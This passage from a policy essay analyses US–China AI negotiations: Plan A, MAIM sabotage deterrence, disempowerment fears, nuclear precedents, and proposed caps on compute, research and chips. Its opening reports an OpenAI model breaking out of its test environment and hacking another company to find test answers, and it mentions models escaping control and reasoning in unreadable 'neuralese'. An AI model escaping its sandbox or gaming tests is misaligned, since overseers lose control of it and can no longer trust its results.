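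He sees two ways this could change. They might be frightened by more accidents like the one in which an OpenAI model broke out of its test environment and hacked another company to look for the test's answers. Or they might conclude that American compute will keep the United States ahead and that superintelligence is only a few years away. A strategy that takes decades to pay off would then be useless, and even six months in which only the United States had superintelligence could be too dangerous to accept.

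Kokotajlo expects Americans to take loss of control more seriously than the Chinese do. But he also expects the United States, because it is ahead, to be more inclined to think the situation is fine and keep going. When the interviewer asked which side was less likely to end up wanting a deal, he guessed the United States, though he didn't feel strongly.

The two governments could therefore refuse a limit for opposite reasons, the United States because it is winning now and China because it expects to win later. News about the race may not help, because it tends to make one side keener on a deal and the other less so. Evidence that the American lead will last gives China a reason to seek a deal and the United States a reason to refuse, and evidence that China is catching up does the reverse. Fear of losing control, however, can push both governments towards a limit at once.

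In *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique of the AI Futures Project's plan, the blogger 1a3orn doubts that China will ever feel the pressure Kokotajlo describes. 1a3orn argues that Chinese leaders may never expect disempowerment, a lasting loss of the ability to defend their country or influence its future. The United States leads by perhaps eight months in AI models, but China leads in making many other things, including batteries, solar panels, electric cars, most metals, power plants, industrial robots and humanoid robots.

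Kokotajlo's argument works only if the American lead lasts, AI advances so fast that an eight-month lead brings dominance in every field, and Chinese leaders realise that this is happening. 1a3orn is unsure about all three. China, a rising and confident country, would have to decide within a few years that only one of the most invasive agreements in history could save it.

Kokotajlo replied that if China caught up, or didn't realise that a gap of a few months could be fatal, his case that China would want a deal would be much weaker. But he added that an American government would then have more reason to want one.

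China's shortage of chips supports Kokotajlo's view of who will lead in AI, but it doesn't rebut 1a3orn's main point, which is about what Chinese leaders will believe. They may know exactly how far behind they are in compute and still think that factories and power plants matter more. Astral Codex Ten's *Why AI Safety Won't Make America Lose The Race With China* argues that China is most likely to dominate in applying AI, and that it has built its strategy around this. Xi's speech fits that description, since he talked about industry, open source and smart home devices and didn't mention racing to superintelligence.

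A China that felt secure might still accept a limit if it feared losing control of AI, but it would probably ask for more in return than one that expected to be helpless.

### Who shapes each government's position

American AI companies have encouraged their government to treat China as the rival to beat. The Cairo Review's essay describes OpenAI and Anthropic as drivers of US policy both to promote American AI and to hold China back. In March 2025, for example, Anthropic urged the government to keep strict export controls on chips. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* argues that the story of a race may rest on misconceptions about what China is trying to do. Interests within the industry differ, however. Export controls handicap the Chinese competitors of American model makers but deprive chip designers such as Nvidia of a large market.

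By September 2026 some of the same companies were also calling for restraint. ABC News reports that Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced a precautionary slowdown but warned that Chinese companies might eventually pull ahead. Sam Altman of OpenAI scaled back his company's development and said that no amount of American competitive pressure should justify recklessness. Amodei signed the White House accord but called it only "a start", while Trump's AI adviser, David Sacks, treated it as if it had achieved its goal.

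Kokotajlo thinks nearly everyone in this contest has a selfish reason to want a limit. If the United States built superintelligence in a race, the president and the head of the winning company might fight over who commanded it, and neither could be sure of winning. Soldiers, officials and ordinary employees could end up living under a dictator no matter who won. This argument partly answers the worry that those deciding whether to race might welcome such power, but it wouldn't persuade a leader confident of beating all domestic rivals.

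Security officials and legislators have mostly pushed to restrict China. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, argued in 2022 that advanced computing was a matter of national security, and two years of export controls followed. Critics of China in Congress supported this approach. More recently, the House Homeland Security Committee has sought penalties for distillation.

The choice of negotiators also matters. At the two countries' first official talks on AI, in Geneva in 2024, the United States brought technical experts to discuss the most extreme risks, while China brought foreign policy experts who wanted export controls lifted. The Carnegie Endowment (2026) concludes that the two sides had expected different conversations. The Treasury leads the new dialogue for the United States, which may make it easier to connect AI with trade.

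Outsiders can see much less of how China reaches its position. Chinese companies look to officials' speeches for guidance, but they also have their own interests. Schaefer notes that as training becomes more expensive, they have more reason to sell access to their models instead of giving the weights away. Kokotajlo assumes, without claiming to have evidence, that Chinese intelligence services have deeply penetrated every American AI company. If they have, China can easily stay close behind the United States and has less reason to make concessions to get a limit.

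Richard Ngo, a former OpenAI researcher, argues that domestic issues may drive AI policy in both countries more than rivalry does. The Cold War gives this some support. Even at its height, Americans fought bitterly over civil rights and the Vietnam War, although that war was itself part of the rivalry with communism. Data centres have already made AI a local issue in the United States. Trump has said that China is behind the anger they cause, but residents disagreed in a report carried by The Star.

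Kokotajlo concedes part of Ngo's argument. He now thinks Plan A too readily adopted the common view in Washington that the United States can't regulate AI until other countries do. Many Americans already want heavy regulation whatever China does. He would have preferred a scenario in which the United States regulated first and sought a deal only if China then raced ahead.

For example, the government could require frontier AI companies to spend 80% of their compute on serving customers and only 20% on research and training. He thinks research and training now take perhaps half. He guesses that this requirement would slow AI progress by 25% or 50%. He expects China to catch up only a little, because its companies would slow down too. He stressed that he hadn't studied the idea in detail.

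He doesn't accept that anyone can predict which domestic issues will matter. Almost everyone he knew expected the public to worry mainly about jobs, but many Americans turned out to worry about AI killing everyone, and others about data centres' water use. So he prefers to ask what would be in each country's interest, though he admits that governments may be confused about their own interests.

If Ngo is right, domestic politics would also change the bargaining between the two powers. A government whose voters insist on a limit will adopt it anyway, so it can't credibly demand concessions from its rival in return. But the rival would have less reason to fear a race and might find it easier to slow down too.

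### Safety in parallel

Sheehan proposes a policy he calls "AI safety in parallel". The United States and China would both keep developing AI, and each would reduce the risks because its own security requires it, whatever the other does. Sheehan thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably impossible for now and treats them as a possible bonus.

The two countries would still talk, mainly to help each other make AI safer. They could compare ways of testing whether a model can design a new pathogen or deliberately escape human control. These exchanges are delicate because learning to test for an ability can be close to learning how to build it. Sheehan favors sharing techniques that add much more to safety than to capability. If a technique made a model 25% safer and only 2% more capable, he says, Americans should want even their adversaries to use it.

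Talks would also show each government what the other is doing. Without information, leaders will assume that their rival has abandoned safety to win the race. An American official can't simply believe a Chinese official who claims to take a risk very seriously, but a long technical conversation often reveals whether the other side has thought about the risk and started building safeguards. This partly addresses the problem that rivals have an incentive to lie, since expertise is harder to fake than good intentions. But a government can understand a danger and still decide to run the risk, as Sheehan acknowledges.

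How much Sheehan's approach can achieve depends on why the two countries are racing. Better information could be enough to calm them in a trust dilemma, but not in a prisoner's dilemma, because the talks would neither detect nor punish a breakout. Acting in parallel also leaves each government to decide how much risk to take, although people in every country would suffer if any government misjudged it. A government that accepted a 10% chance of losing control of AI for a good chance of dominance could follow Sheehan's advice in full and keep racing. He acknowledges that the approach may prove insufficient.

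He also insists that China must not use the talks to offer more safety in exchange for chips. Safety is a complicated and changing problem, and he doesn't think a government will solve it by making half-hearted concessions. If Chinese officials only want such a trade, he would walk away. His argument is more convincing for research and testing, which require real effort, than for a ceiling on training compute. A government could obey a ceiling for purely selfish reasons, and its rival would only need to check that it did.

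McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, thinks Beijing won't negotiate on AI safety in good faith, and recommends a narrow dialogue combined with maximum pressure through export controls. The Chinese delegation at the 2024 Geneva talks was mainly interested in chips, which supports his suspicion, but those talks took place before Xi began to speak publicly about AI and loss of control. Scholars at Fudan University in Shanghai hope for something closer to Sheehan's approach, and thought the May summit was valuable for developing a shared understanding of "bottom lines" and keeping the dialogue going.

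## Fear of losing all power, and what a state would do about it

A government can tolerate being behind in AI, but it has much more reason to take risks if it expects disempowerment, a lasting loss of the ability to defend itself or influence its future.

Falling behind is milder than losing all power. In the first half of the 20th century, Britain lost its lead in wealth and naval power to the United States, yet it could still defend itself and run its own affairs. A country that loses markets to a rival's AI can protect its industries or rebuild them. Even a state under ordinary coercion, such as sanctions or a threat over a disputed island, can refuse to comply and endure the consequences, whereas a disempowered state's refusal would make no difference.

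### What would count as disempowerment

AI that neutralised a rival's nuclear deterrent would come closest to the definition, because nuclear weapons now protect weak states from strong ones. In a chapter of *The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (Kreps, Brundage and colleagues, 2025), Fearon gives the example of North Korea, whose population is less than half of South Korea's and 7% of the United States', but whose nuclear forces make it quite secure against invasion. A state that lost this protection might have to accept whatever a stronger rival demanded. The loss would also have to last. Fearon expects that a cyberattack on nuclear command systems would disable them only temporarily, so the attacker would have to destroy the weapons or overthrow the government before the systems recovered.

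A state that secretly achieved an intelligence explosion would still need time to disempower its rivals. It would have to turn new ideas into weapons or some other means of control, which takes factories, training and thousands of small decisions. Secrecy makes this period more dangerous because a rival that doesn't know about the project can't use the time to respond. A rival that finds out late can't tell how much time is left and may assume there is almost none.

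A six-month lead in commercial models is far too small to threaten a rival with the loss of all power. China has trailed the United States by about that much for years and can still defend itself. Lawfare argues for calm on historical grounds, because weapons have usually spread quickly to other countries able to build them, and AI should spread faster still. During an intelligence explosion, however, a six-month lead could mean a large gap in capability and give a rival good reason for alarm.

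Mass production of military robots could allow one country to conquer another that had no nuclear weapons, but it would probably not be enough to conquer a nuclear power. Fearon argues that invading a country remains dangerous as long as it can hit back at the invader's cities with nuclear weapons, however many AI-controlled drones the invader has. A nuclear power might still lose territory it didn't value enough to risk nuclear war over. Robot factories also take time to build and are hard to hide, so a rival would have some warning. Americans may fear mass-produced military robots more than the Chinese do, since China leads in making robots.

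### Could AI give one state lasting dominance?

Fear of disempowerment could lead both powers to hold back. The argument for this has four steps:

1. Advanced AI could give one state lasting dominance.
2. A state that expected a rival to gain such dominance would take extreme risks to prevent it.
3. Rivals can see the danger coming in time to act.
4. Each side therefore gains by avoiding anything that would convince the other it is about to lose all power.

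Fearon rejects the opening claim, at least for dominance over nuclear powers. To avoid nuclear retaliation, a state would need to either destroy its rival's nuclear weapons in a single surprise attack or build a nearly perfect defence against them. In a surprise attack, the attacker would have to find and destroy submarines, mobile launchers, bombers and hidden warheads almost simultaneously. Thousands of uncertain steps would have to go right, and nobody could rehearse the whole attack. Fearon can't see how even a superintelligent system could reliably estimate the chance of success. The target could also make the problem harder at will, for example by adding decoys.

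He thinks a perfect defence is even less likely. Missiles can change course unpredictably, and nuclear weapons can be delivered in other ways. Russia has developed Poseidon, a very long-range nuclear-powered torpedo, apparently in part because it worried about American missile defences.

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, emphasize the speed of invention more than any particular weapon. A state with sole access to superintelligence could keep developing and fielding new weapons faster than its rivals could counter them. Fearon's countermeasures take time, and he acknowledges that this delay could matter, but the attacker also needs time to build what its AI has designed. His objection therefore looks strong if the lead lasts a few months, but weaker if it lasts long enough for AI to transform a country's factories. He concedes that an AI able to control people's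 minds would defeat the objection altogether.

Even if Fearon is right about the weapons, leaders may not agree with him. Karl Mueller of RAND, a US research institute, argues in the same collection that stability depends more on what leaders believe about AI than on what it can do. A government that wrongly thought its deterrent was about to fail would have the same reason to attack as one that was right.

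### How much would a frightened state risk?

Mueller cites Japan in 1941 as a state that started a disastrous war out of strategic desperation, and thinks Chinese leaders facing a decisive defeat in the AI race might feel similarly. But states have accepted enormous losses of power. The Soviet Union had thousands of nuclear weapons in 1991 and still dissolved without a major war. Its collapse came largely from within, though, so there was no foreign project to attack.

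Wildeford and Delaney offer a stronger reason for doubt in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*. China's leaders may prefer the risk of American domination to the risk of nuclear war. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might respond to a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, and a missile strike on an American data centre would be even more provocative.

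Hendrycks and Khoja reply that governments don't have to be certain about superintelligence to act, because intelligence agencies and cyber commands spy on rivals and prepare to disrupt their technology even when the stakes are low. This is a good argument that states will take small risks, but it doesn't show that they would take extreme ones.

In *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, Mazarr sees no sign that either government yet fears sudden defeat, so the best evidence about what frightened governments do comes from the history of nuclear weapons.

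In the early 1960s, American leaders feared that China was about to get a nuclear bomb. In July 1963 President Kennedy asked his envoy in Moscow, Averell Harriman, to find out whether the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, would act against the Chinese programme or tolerate American action against it. Khrushchev wasn't interested. Officials in Washington then studied options ranging from sabotage to air strikes.

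In April 1964, Robert Johnson, a State Department planner, concluded that the threat from a Chinese nuclear force didn't justify the risks of attacking China's nuclear sites. He expected the force to stay small for many years and to face an overwhelming American one, so China would have little reason to use it first. An attack would probably only delay the programme, since China could rebuild and the United States couldn't be sure it had found every important site. China might also retaliate elsewhere in Asia. On 15 September, President Lyndon Johnson and his senior advisers decided they would rather let China test a bomb than launch an unprovoked attack. China tested its first bomb on 16 October.

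On 7 June 1981 Israeli aircraft destroyed Osirak, a French-built reactor near Baghdad. Prime Minister Menachem Begin thought that Iraqi nuclear weapons could destroy Israel and spoke of preventing another Holocaust. Diplomacy with France had not stopped the project. Begin wanted to attack before the reactor started operating, because bombing it afterwards could have spread radioactive material over Baghdad. He also feared that the election at the end of the month would bring in a government unwilling to attack.

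The two governments differed most in how far they trusted deterrence. American officials expected to deter a nuclear-armed China much as they deterred the Soviet Union. Begin would not rely on deterrence to protect a country so small that a few bombs might destroy it. An attack was also more promising for Israel, because Iraq had a single exposed reactor and was already at war with Iran, whereas China had a huge army and several nuclear sites far inland.

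The strike destroyed the reactor, but Iraq then started a secret effort to enrich uranium. Inspectors discovered how large the effort was only after the 1991 Gulf War. Historians still argue about whether Israel delayed an Iraqi bomb or made Iraq try harder to get one.

A state that feared a rival's superintelligence would, like Israel, expect to lose a great deal and, like the United States in 1964, face a strong target. Neither case shows what a state does when both are true. The targets in those cases, Iraq and China, didn't yet have nuclear weapons, but the United States and China both have them now. The history supports a weaker claim, that a government afraid for its survival may attack if it thinks it can keep the retaliation tolerable. Such a government would have good reason to look first for options short of open war.

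### Deterrence by sabotage

MAIM relies on those lesser measures, with harsher ones in reserve. If every state expects its rivals to sabotage a bid for AI dominance before it succeeds, none has much reason to make one. States under MAIM threaten to act first, rather than to retaliate after an attack as in nuclear deterrence, so the threat can work even if the victim never learns who carried out the sabotage. Hendrycks and Khoja compare this approach to American efforts to stop Iran's nuclear programme.

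They think AI projects are currently easy to disrupt. The largest data centres are too big and too hot to bury easily. Security at most AI companies is poor, and a powerful state could block the supply of the best chips for months or years.

MAIM's escalation ladder starts with covert sabotage, then moves to open cyberattacks, physical attacks on data centres, and finally wider hostilities, which could include attacks on targets unrelated to AI. MIRI's *Refining MAIM* (2025) gives two reasons to escalate gradually. The target gets chances to back down, and an attacker unsure whether the milder measures will work can try them first.

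Since a rival could misread any of these steps, Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang propose several measures to keep the arrangement stable:

- Governments tell each other in advance what would provoke each response, and keep discussing their red lines, the thresholds that would trigger sabotage.
- They build data centres far from cities, so that an attack would kill few civilians.
- They allow inspections and other checks, so that a rival can tell a dangerous project from a data centre serving ordinary customers.
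- They avoid protecting their AI projects so heavily that rivals could no longer disrupt them.

The last measure, though it sounds perverse, keeps both sides vulnerable, and MAIM deters only if they are. Hendrycks and Khoja hope deterrence would later develop into agreements with formal verification, because wary governments won't accept a halt they can neither check nor enforce.

Wildeford and Delaney note that a nuclear missile launch is unmistakable, while AI advances in small steps, none of which clearly justifies an attack. The MAIM paper suggests drawing the red line at fully automated AI research, which it calls an "intelligence recursion". MIRI objects that this is about as late as a state could react. Automated research is also hard to separate from permitted work, since a model that is better at programming is usually better at AI research too, and developers can add to a model's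 abilities after its main training is over.

Hendrycks and Khoja answer that red lines don't have to be exact. American generals have suggested that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack on critical infrastructure could bring a nuclear response, and rivals seem unwilling to test how destructive it would have to be. Laws that use vague words such as "reasonable" also still constrain people. The comparison with cyberattacks is limited, however, because everyone would know if the power grid failed, while a company could hand over its research to AI systems without any visible change at its data centres.

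The argument for restraint also assumes that rivals would notice a bid for dominance in time. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that what foreign governments can most easily observe, such as chips and data centres, is a poor guide to progress. DeepSeek's R1 model surprised American officials in January 2025 because it owed much to better algorithms. The United States might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud service and mistake this for a race to superintelligence, or it might miss a new method and respond too late. Better spying would help prevent both errors, but a rival could easily take it for an attempt to steal the technology.

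Nuclear history gives some support to this worry. In August 1964, American intelligence expected China's first nuclear test after the end of the year, and analysts had expected a plutonium bomb. China tested a uranium bomb that October.

In reply, Hendrycks and Khoja cite projections that a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence, which would leave time to disrupt it. They also say that poor visibility makes any AI race dangerous, with or without MAIM, and that MAIM's inspections would reduce the problem. MIRI considers this circular, because a government needs inspections to know when a threat is justified, but under MAIM it obtains inspections by making threats. To break the circle, it might have to threaten things unrelated to dangerous AI, which the other side would resist as blackmail.

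If states agreed to inspections without threats, they would avoid this difficulty, but deterrence would then depend on the kind of agreement it was meant to produce. A government would also have to act on earlier and less certain signs if a recursion took only days or weeks.

Mazarr thinks that neither country could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without using nuclear weapons. He fears that if both sides planned such attacks anyway, they would watch each other with near paranoia and might start a war over ambiguous evidence. Wildeford and Delaney add that people regard training an AI as normal business and bombing a data centre as outrageous. That difference may be shrinking. In March 2026 Iran bombed Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates and Bahrain, although it was already in conflict with the United States and the data centres were not on American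 soil.

Lesser sabotage is safer but may not achieve much. MIRI argues that developers could usually return to a saved version of a damaged model and continue. In simulated crises that MIRI's author had taken part in or knew of, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, and both continued developing AI, but more slowly. The author says the sample was small.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful without stopping a determined state. They argue that sabotage makes racing slower and more expensive, and that a state reveals its intentions if it carries on, turning down inspections and fortifying its data centres. This reasonably defends sabotage as a way to slow a race, but it gives up much of the claim that no state would dare to start one. Sabotage could still help negotiators, because states have reason to accept more deals when the alternative to a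 deal is worse. But the same attacks could start the war that a deal was supposed to prevent.

### What could lower the fear

If frightening a rival is dangerous, both sides should want to reassure each other, but a leading state has an alternative. Wildeford and Delaney describe a strategy in which the United States would preserve its chance of winning outright by promising massive retaliation for any sabotage, fortifying its AI projects and concealing how advanced they were. They call this strategy risky, but not obviously riskier than MAIM without clear red lines.

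Hendrycks and Khoja reply that a secretive, heavily fortified race would cause panic and uncontrolled escalation. This should persuade a leader who believes the rival could panic, but a leader who is confident that the rival would never dare to attack has less reason to hold back. Reassurance and deterrence therefore partly depend on each other.

Sarah Kreps, the political scientist who wrote the collection's opening essay, questions whether going slowly would be reassuring. She thinks the greatest danger is a long period of uncertainty before AGI arrives, and that a faster but more transparent race could be more stable. Miles Brundage, formerly of OpenAI, argues in the next essay that racing encourages companies and countries to neglect safety and security. Kreps's proposal also requires openness from racing competitors, who would have strong reasons to keep secrets.

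Mazarr suggests that the United States and China reassure each other by formally committing not to attack each other's AI projects and to show restraint in how they use new AI capabilities. He doesn't expect these promises to be enough, because the two governments trust each other so little. The promises would also help the country that is ahead in AI more than the one behind. If the United States stayed ahead, a mutual promise not to attack would protect its projects, while China would give up a means of stopping an American bid for dominance without getting any limit on the bid itself.

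Openness addresses the fear of a secret project more directly. Governments could let foreign experts see what their largest data centres are doing, or have American and Chinese companies develop some AI together. Mueller suggests that even bringing other countries into an American project might make it less threatening to China, if China believed that America's allies would moderate American behaviour. But openness at one site proves little about another, and a rival can also use the information that reassures it to catch up or choose targets.

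A state could also leave its AI projects deliberately vulnerable, as MAIM recommends. Mueller doubts this would be practical for the United States, whose AI industry is large, has many redundant parts and belongs to several private companies. The vulnerability would have to be severe enough for a rival to believe it could punish American misbehaviour. Mazarr instead wants data centres dispersed, hidden and defended so that no one could expect a first strike to succeed. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) similarly recommends making the AI industry more resilient and developing ways to counter a rival's AI-enabled weapons.

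These recommendations conflict because they address different fears. If a state fortifies its data centres against attack, it will feel safer, but a rival that fears what those data centres will produce will feel less safe.

Strengthening nuclear deterrents mostly avoids this conflict. Fearon argues that a state can keep its ability to retaliate even against a rival with much better AI, for example by isolating command systems from outside networks and making its launchers harder to find. A government that did this wouldn't have to trust its rival's promises, and it would be less likely to see AI as a threat to its existence. But strengthening deterrents could set off a costly nuclear arms race, and some changes in how a state controls its weapons could make accidents more likely.

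The leading state could ease its rival's fear by promising not to build defences that threatened the rival's deterrent. China might not believe such a promise from the United States, which withdrew in 2002 from the treaty that had limited American and Soviet missile defences for 30 years. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum consider preventive war especially plausible when the state nearing AGI cannot credibly promise not to use it for domination. This inability is a severe form of the commitment problem.

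Even sincere reassurance may fail. Mueller warns that reputations change slowly and that a suspicious government can nearly always find something that confirms its suspicions. Such a government will believe actions over words when the two conflict, so an American government that promised restraint while racing hard would probably convince nobody in Beijing. Even if it did slow down, it might not change many minds quickly.

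He also advises the leading state not to exaggerate the military advantages AGI would bring. The US government has limited control over this, because AI companies attract investors by predicting enormous changes, and those predictions reach Beijing too.

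## Which activities would have to stop, and whom each limit favours

A promise not to seek dominance means little until the two governments agree on what each must stop doing. They could cap the compute used for training, stop AI systems from running AI research, ban certain research by people, stop building new chips and data centres, or forbid particular uses of AI. Each limit would disadvantage one country more than the other, so the governments would bargain over which limits to adopt and how strict to make them.

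### Training above a compute threshold

The MIRI draft by Scher and colleagues sets several caps on training and limits how many chips anyone may keep outside monitored sites.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
|---|---|
| Any training run above 10²⁴ FLOP | Banned |
| Post-training above 10²³ FLOP | Banned |
| Other training above 10²² FLOP | Needs advance notice, approved methods and written consent from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
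| Smaller training runs | Free of oversight |
| A chip cluster larger than 16 H100-equivalents | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

Post-training is any training that follows a model's main run. Under the draft, all further training of a model made before the agreement counts as post-training. By mid-2025 developers had trained between 50 and 100 models with more than 10²⁴ FLOP and published the weights of many of them. Governments can't stop people from using those models, but they could stop developers from greatly improving them.

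The top threshold, 10²⁴ FLOP, is low enough that companies well behind the frontier would have to stop too. Training China's DeepSeek-V3 took about 3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. Scher and colleagues chose a low number because nobody knows what scale of training becomes dangerous, and because better algorithms will get more out of the same compute. People could still run existing models. Regulators could also exempt projects they considered safe, such as self-driving cars and medical technology, even above the threshold.

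The limit on chip clusters makes the training cap harder to evade. Sixteen H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would need about a week to reach 10²² FLOP and two years to reach 10²⁴. The owner of a hidden cluster that size could therefore do some unmonitored training, but a banned run would be impractically slow. States would have 120 days to find all larger clusters and bring them into declared facilities.

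A numerical limit on training compute is fairly clear, and the draft closes some obvious loopholes. For example, a developer can't lower the count by using less precise arithmetic. But compute is only an indirect measure of what a model can do. Scher and colleagues would rather limit abilities directly, but nobody can reliably predict them before training. Barnett adds that some models become more capable when they run longer on each problem, which a training cap doesn't restrict.

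Under a common ceiling, the country with the most compute loses the most. At the speed the draft assumes for each H100, the Horinger data centre in China could reach 10²⁴ FLOP in about three and a half hours if it used all its chips on one run. Colossus 2, the largest American site, would need about a quarter of an hour, but the time saved would be of almost no use for training.

The extra chips would still be useful for running models, however, and American companies would keep the best existing models. Chinese companies couldn't legally train anything on the same scale to match them. Under the agreement Scher and colleagues propose, the United States therefore couldn't extend its lead, and China would find it hard to close the gap. This is more exact than their statement that the United States would give up its lead.

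### How long a training cap would work

A training cap works only while dangerous models need large, monitored clusters and models small enough to escape the cap are harmless. Barnett expects better algorithms to undermine both conditions. At the low end of the estimates he collects, algorithms become 3 times as efficient each year. At that rate, a model that took 10²⁴ FLOP to train when the agreement began would take 10²² FLOP a little over four years later, and nobody would have to report the training run. At the high end, 60 times a year, the same drop would take less than 14 months.

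Governments could respond by lowering the thresholds, but they would then have to monitor smaller and smaller clusters. Barnett thinks limits based on compute would probably become infeasible if a single consumer graphics chip could train a dangerous model. Distributed training, which spreads one run across many small sites, could also evade the limit on clusters. Companies and smaller groups continue to publish research on doing this efficiently.

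Barnett gives no date by which such rules would stop being enforceable. He says there are no clear "points of no return", because nobody knows how many untracked chips would be too many, or how to measure whether a model could set off dangerous progress by itself.

He ranks the losses by how easily governments could undo them. A state that refuses inspections could later agree to them. Recovering chips that have spread widely would be difficult, and undoing better algorithms or the creation of a dangerous model would be almost impossible. He therefore advises governments to act before they have clear warning. He also thinks restraint lasting more than a few months would require some limits on research.

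### AI systems that do AI research

Plan A's main ban is on intelligence explosions. Kokotajlo told 80,000 Hours that developers could still improve their models every year and sell them, but progress would stay closer to its past pace.

This line is as hard to draw as MAIM's red line. An inspector would also have to know what each model was working on, which Scher and colleagues consider much harder to check than whether someone is training a new model.

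Their draft mostly avoids the problem by trying to stop training before models can automate research. In August 2025 they thought existing models were not obviously capable enough to do much to speed up work on creating superintelligence. Forecasters now expect full automation sooner than they did then, so an agreement signed now might need the more intrusive monitoring from the start.

A cruder limit would cap the compute that companies use for research, whether humans or AIs do the research. Kokotajlo, for example, proposes that frontier companies use at least 80% of their compute to serve customers. He thinks this limit would be relatively easy to enforce, because a government would only need to know roughly what kind of work each data centre was doing.

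The United States would lose the most from a ban on AI-run research, because it has the best models and the most chips to run them as researchers. For the same reason, the ban would ease Chinese fears of disempowerment more than most other limits would. An American government that expected to win an intelligence explosion would want a lot in return for accepting the ban.

### Research by people, and new model designs

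If AI improves through both more compute and better ideas, a cap on compute alone leaves the ideas free. Scher and colleagues illustrate the danger with the transformer, the model design behind today's chatbots. By one estimate it cut the compute needed for a given ability by a factor of about seven, equal to roughly two years of ordinary progress. Under their draft, states would restrict four kinds of work:

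- training methods that would greatly increase the abilities of general-purpose AI, or greatly reduce the compute it needs
- distributed training, and other methods designed to evade the thresholds
- advances in making AI chips
- designs for faster or more efficient AI chips.

A technical body would sort this work into "controlled" research, which states would monitor, and "prohibited" research, which they could not conduct, fund, teach or publish. Work on specific applications, including drug discovery, climate modelling and robots for particular tasks, would remain legal. The draft has a precedent in American law, which since 1946 has treated some information about nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it, even in a private company.

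The wording leaves officials to judge when an improvement is large enough to count, since a method that helps a model discover drugs might also make it better at everything else. Plan A doesn't set that threshold in advance. According to *Total research transparency would be nice*, an essay on the Effective Altruism Forum, countries would let each other see all AI research, discuss whatever worried them and perhaps agree to ban it. 1a3orn objects that this leaves the deal without a procedure for making decisions.

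The two proposals also differ on publication. Scher and colleagues would forbid people to publish prohibited research, whereas Plan A requires companies to publish almost everything about how they train models, in the hope that companies will invest less in new algorithms they can't keep secret.

In the online discussion of the AI Futures Project's announcement of the plan, one commenter argued that this would backfire, since AI has advanced largely because researchers gave their ideas away. The commenter wanted penalties for spreading new advances. Someone on the project's side replied that restricting speech would make it harder for the public to assess the risks. Another participant noted that if only the American and Chinese governments knew of an extremely efficient algorithm, each could secretly use it. According to another comment, one of the plan's authors has since accepted that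 slowing algorithmic progress will depend more on regulation than on publication.

Compulsory publication would favour countries behind the United States, because American companies have more secrets worth learning. Secrecy would put those countries at a disadvantage, although Chinese companies might still obtain American ideas through espionage.

The restrictions on chip research would probably fall hardest on China, which needs better chips to catch up. The MIRI draft doesn't settle whether copying what Nvidia or TSMC can already do would count as an advance. It also requires the treaty's governing council to approve any sale of chipmaking equipment between members by consensus. The council would begin with only the United States and China, so Washington could keep blocking sales of the best machines to China.

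### Chips, factories and data centres

Limits on physical things are the clearest. Scher and colleagues say that inspectors could tell current AI chips from phone chips by their large high-bandwidth memory and specialised circuits for multiplying matrices, the main arithmetic of AI. Under their draft, factories could keep making AI chips if monitors tracked every one. The council could also cap annual production at a level that let members replace worn-out chips and expand modestly, but not stockpile chips for a breakout.

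One commenter in the AI Futures Project's discussion proposed going much further by destroying many existing chips, the factories that make them and the lithography machines those factories need. The commenter guessed that if the deal later collapsed, it would take 10 to 20 years to rebuild the supply chain and train frontier AI again, which would leave time to negotiate another deal.

The Plan A side replied that this might be as good as Plan A, but would make a secret project more dangerous. A hidden site with 100,000 chips would be insignificant in a world full of data centres, but in a world with almost none, its operators could slowly improve their algorithms and end up far ahead. The commenter thought spies would probably find the site, and governments serious enough to destroy their own factories would then bomb it.

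A halt to the construction of computing clusters would cost American companies the most money. The Carnegie Endowment reports that the largest of them will spend about $670 billion on clusters in 2026, roughly 2% of US GDP. China would lose less business but more of its future position, because a halt would lock in its small share of the world's chips. Taiwan would lose much of its most valuable industry and might not have a vote on the halt.

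### Military and public uses

Governments could also let development continue and restrict only what people do with AI. Arms control has often taken this form. The Protocol on Blinding Laser Weapons, for instance, forbids states to use or transfer lasers specifically designed to blind people permanently. The definition is fairly clear, but Scher and colleagues point out that the protocol doesn't ban testing or building these weapons. A ban on certain AI weapons could have the same gap, which would matter more because an army could load new software onto weapons it already had.

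A ban on a particular use of AI is easiest to agree on when neither side wants that use. In November 2024, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that people should keep control over any decision to use nuclear weapons. Neither country gave up much by doing so, and both remained free to develop AI as fast as they liked.

Limits on public release have a similar weakness, because the company that made a model could still use it for research.

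Plan A would limit physical industry. According to the LessWrong post *Plan A by AI 2040*, participating countries would confine factories and robots run by AI to special economic zones and cap economic growth at one doubling a year. That cap is far above current growth rates, but China leads in making robots and might do better than the United States without it. A limit on selling AI services abroad would hurt American companies more than Chinese ones.

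### Freezing software or hardware

Governments that want to slow AI progress without halting it have to choose what to restrict. Plan A would restrict software, meaning algorithms and training methods, and let compute grow. Companies could research new methods, but a Consortium of participating countries would decide which were too dangerous to use.

Kokotajlo defended this choice to 80,000 Hours. He suspects that larger versions of familiar models are only slightly more dangerous, whereas new designs can break the techniques that keep AI under control. Spare compute can also be used to make AI safer. Many models now reason in a chain of thought written in ordinary language, but a more efficient design might reason in "neuralese", internal numbers that people can't read. If readable reasoning needed ten times as much compute, a country whose compute was growing fast could have enough for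 it within a year or two.

In Forethought's *Plan A’s problem with dry tinder*, Tom Davidson argues that the growth in compute under Plan A would make a collapse of the deal much more dangerous. Plan A's projections have the world's compute growing about 100-fold by 2033 and about another 100-fold by 2040. The AI Futures Project estimates that each tenfold rise makes an intelligence explosion about five times faster. If the deal collapsed in 2033, an explosion would therefore be about 25 times faster than before the deal, so one that would have taken a year would take about two weeks. If the deal collapsed in 2040, the same explosion would be about 625 times faster and take less than a day.

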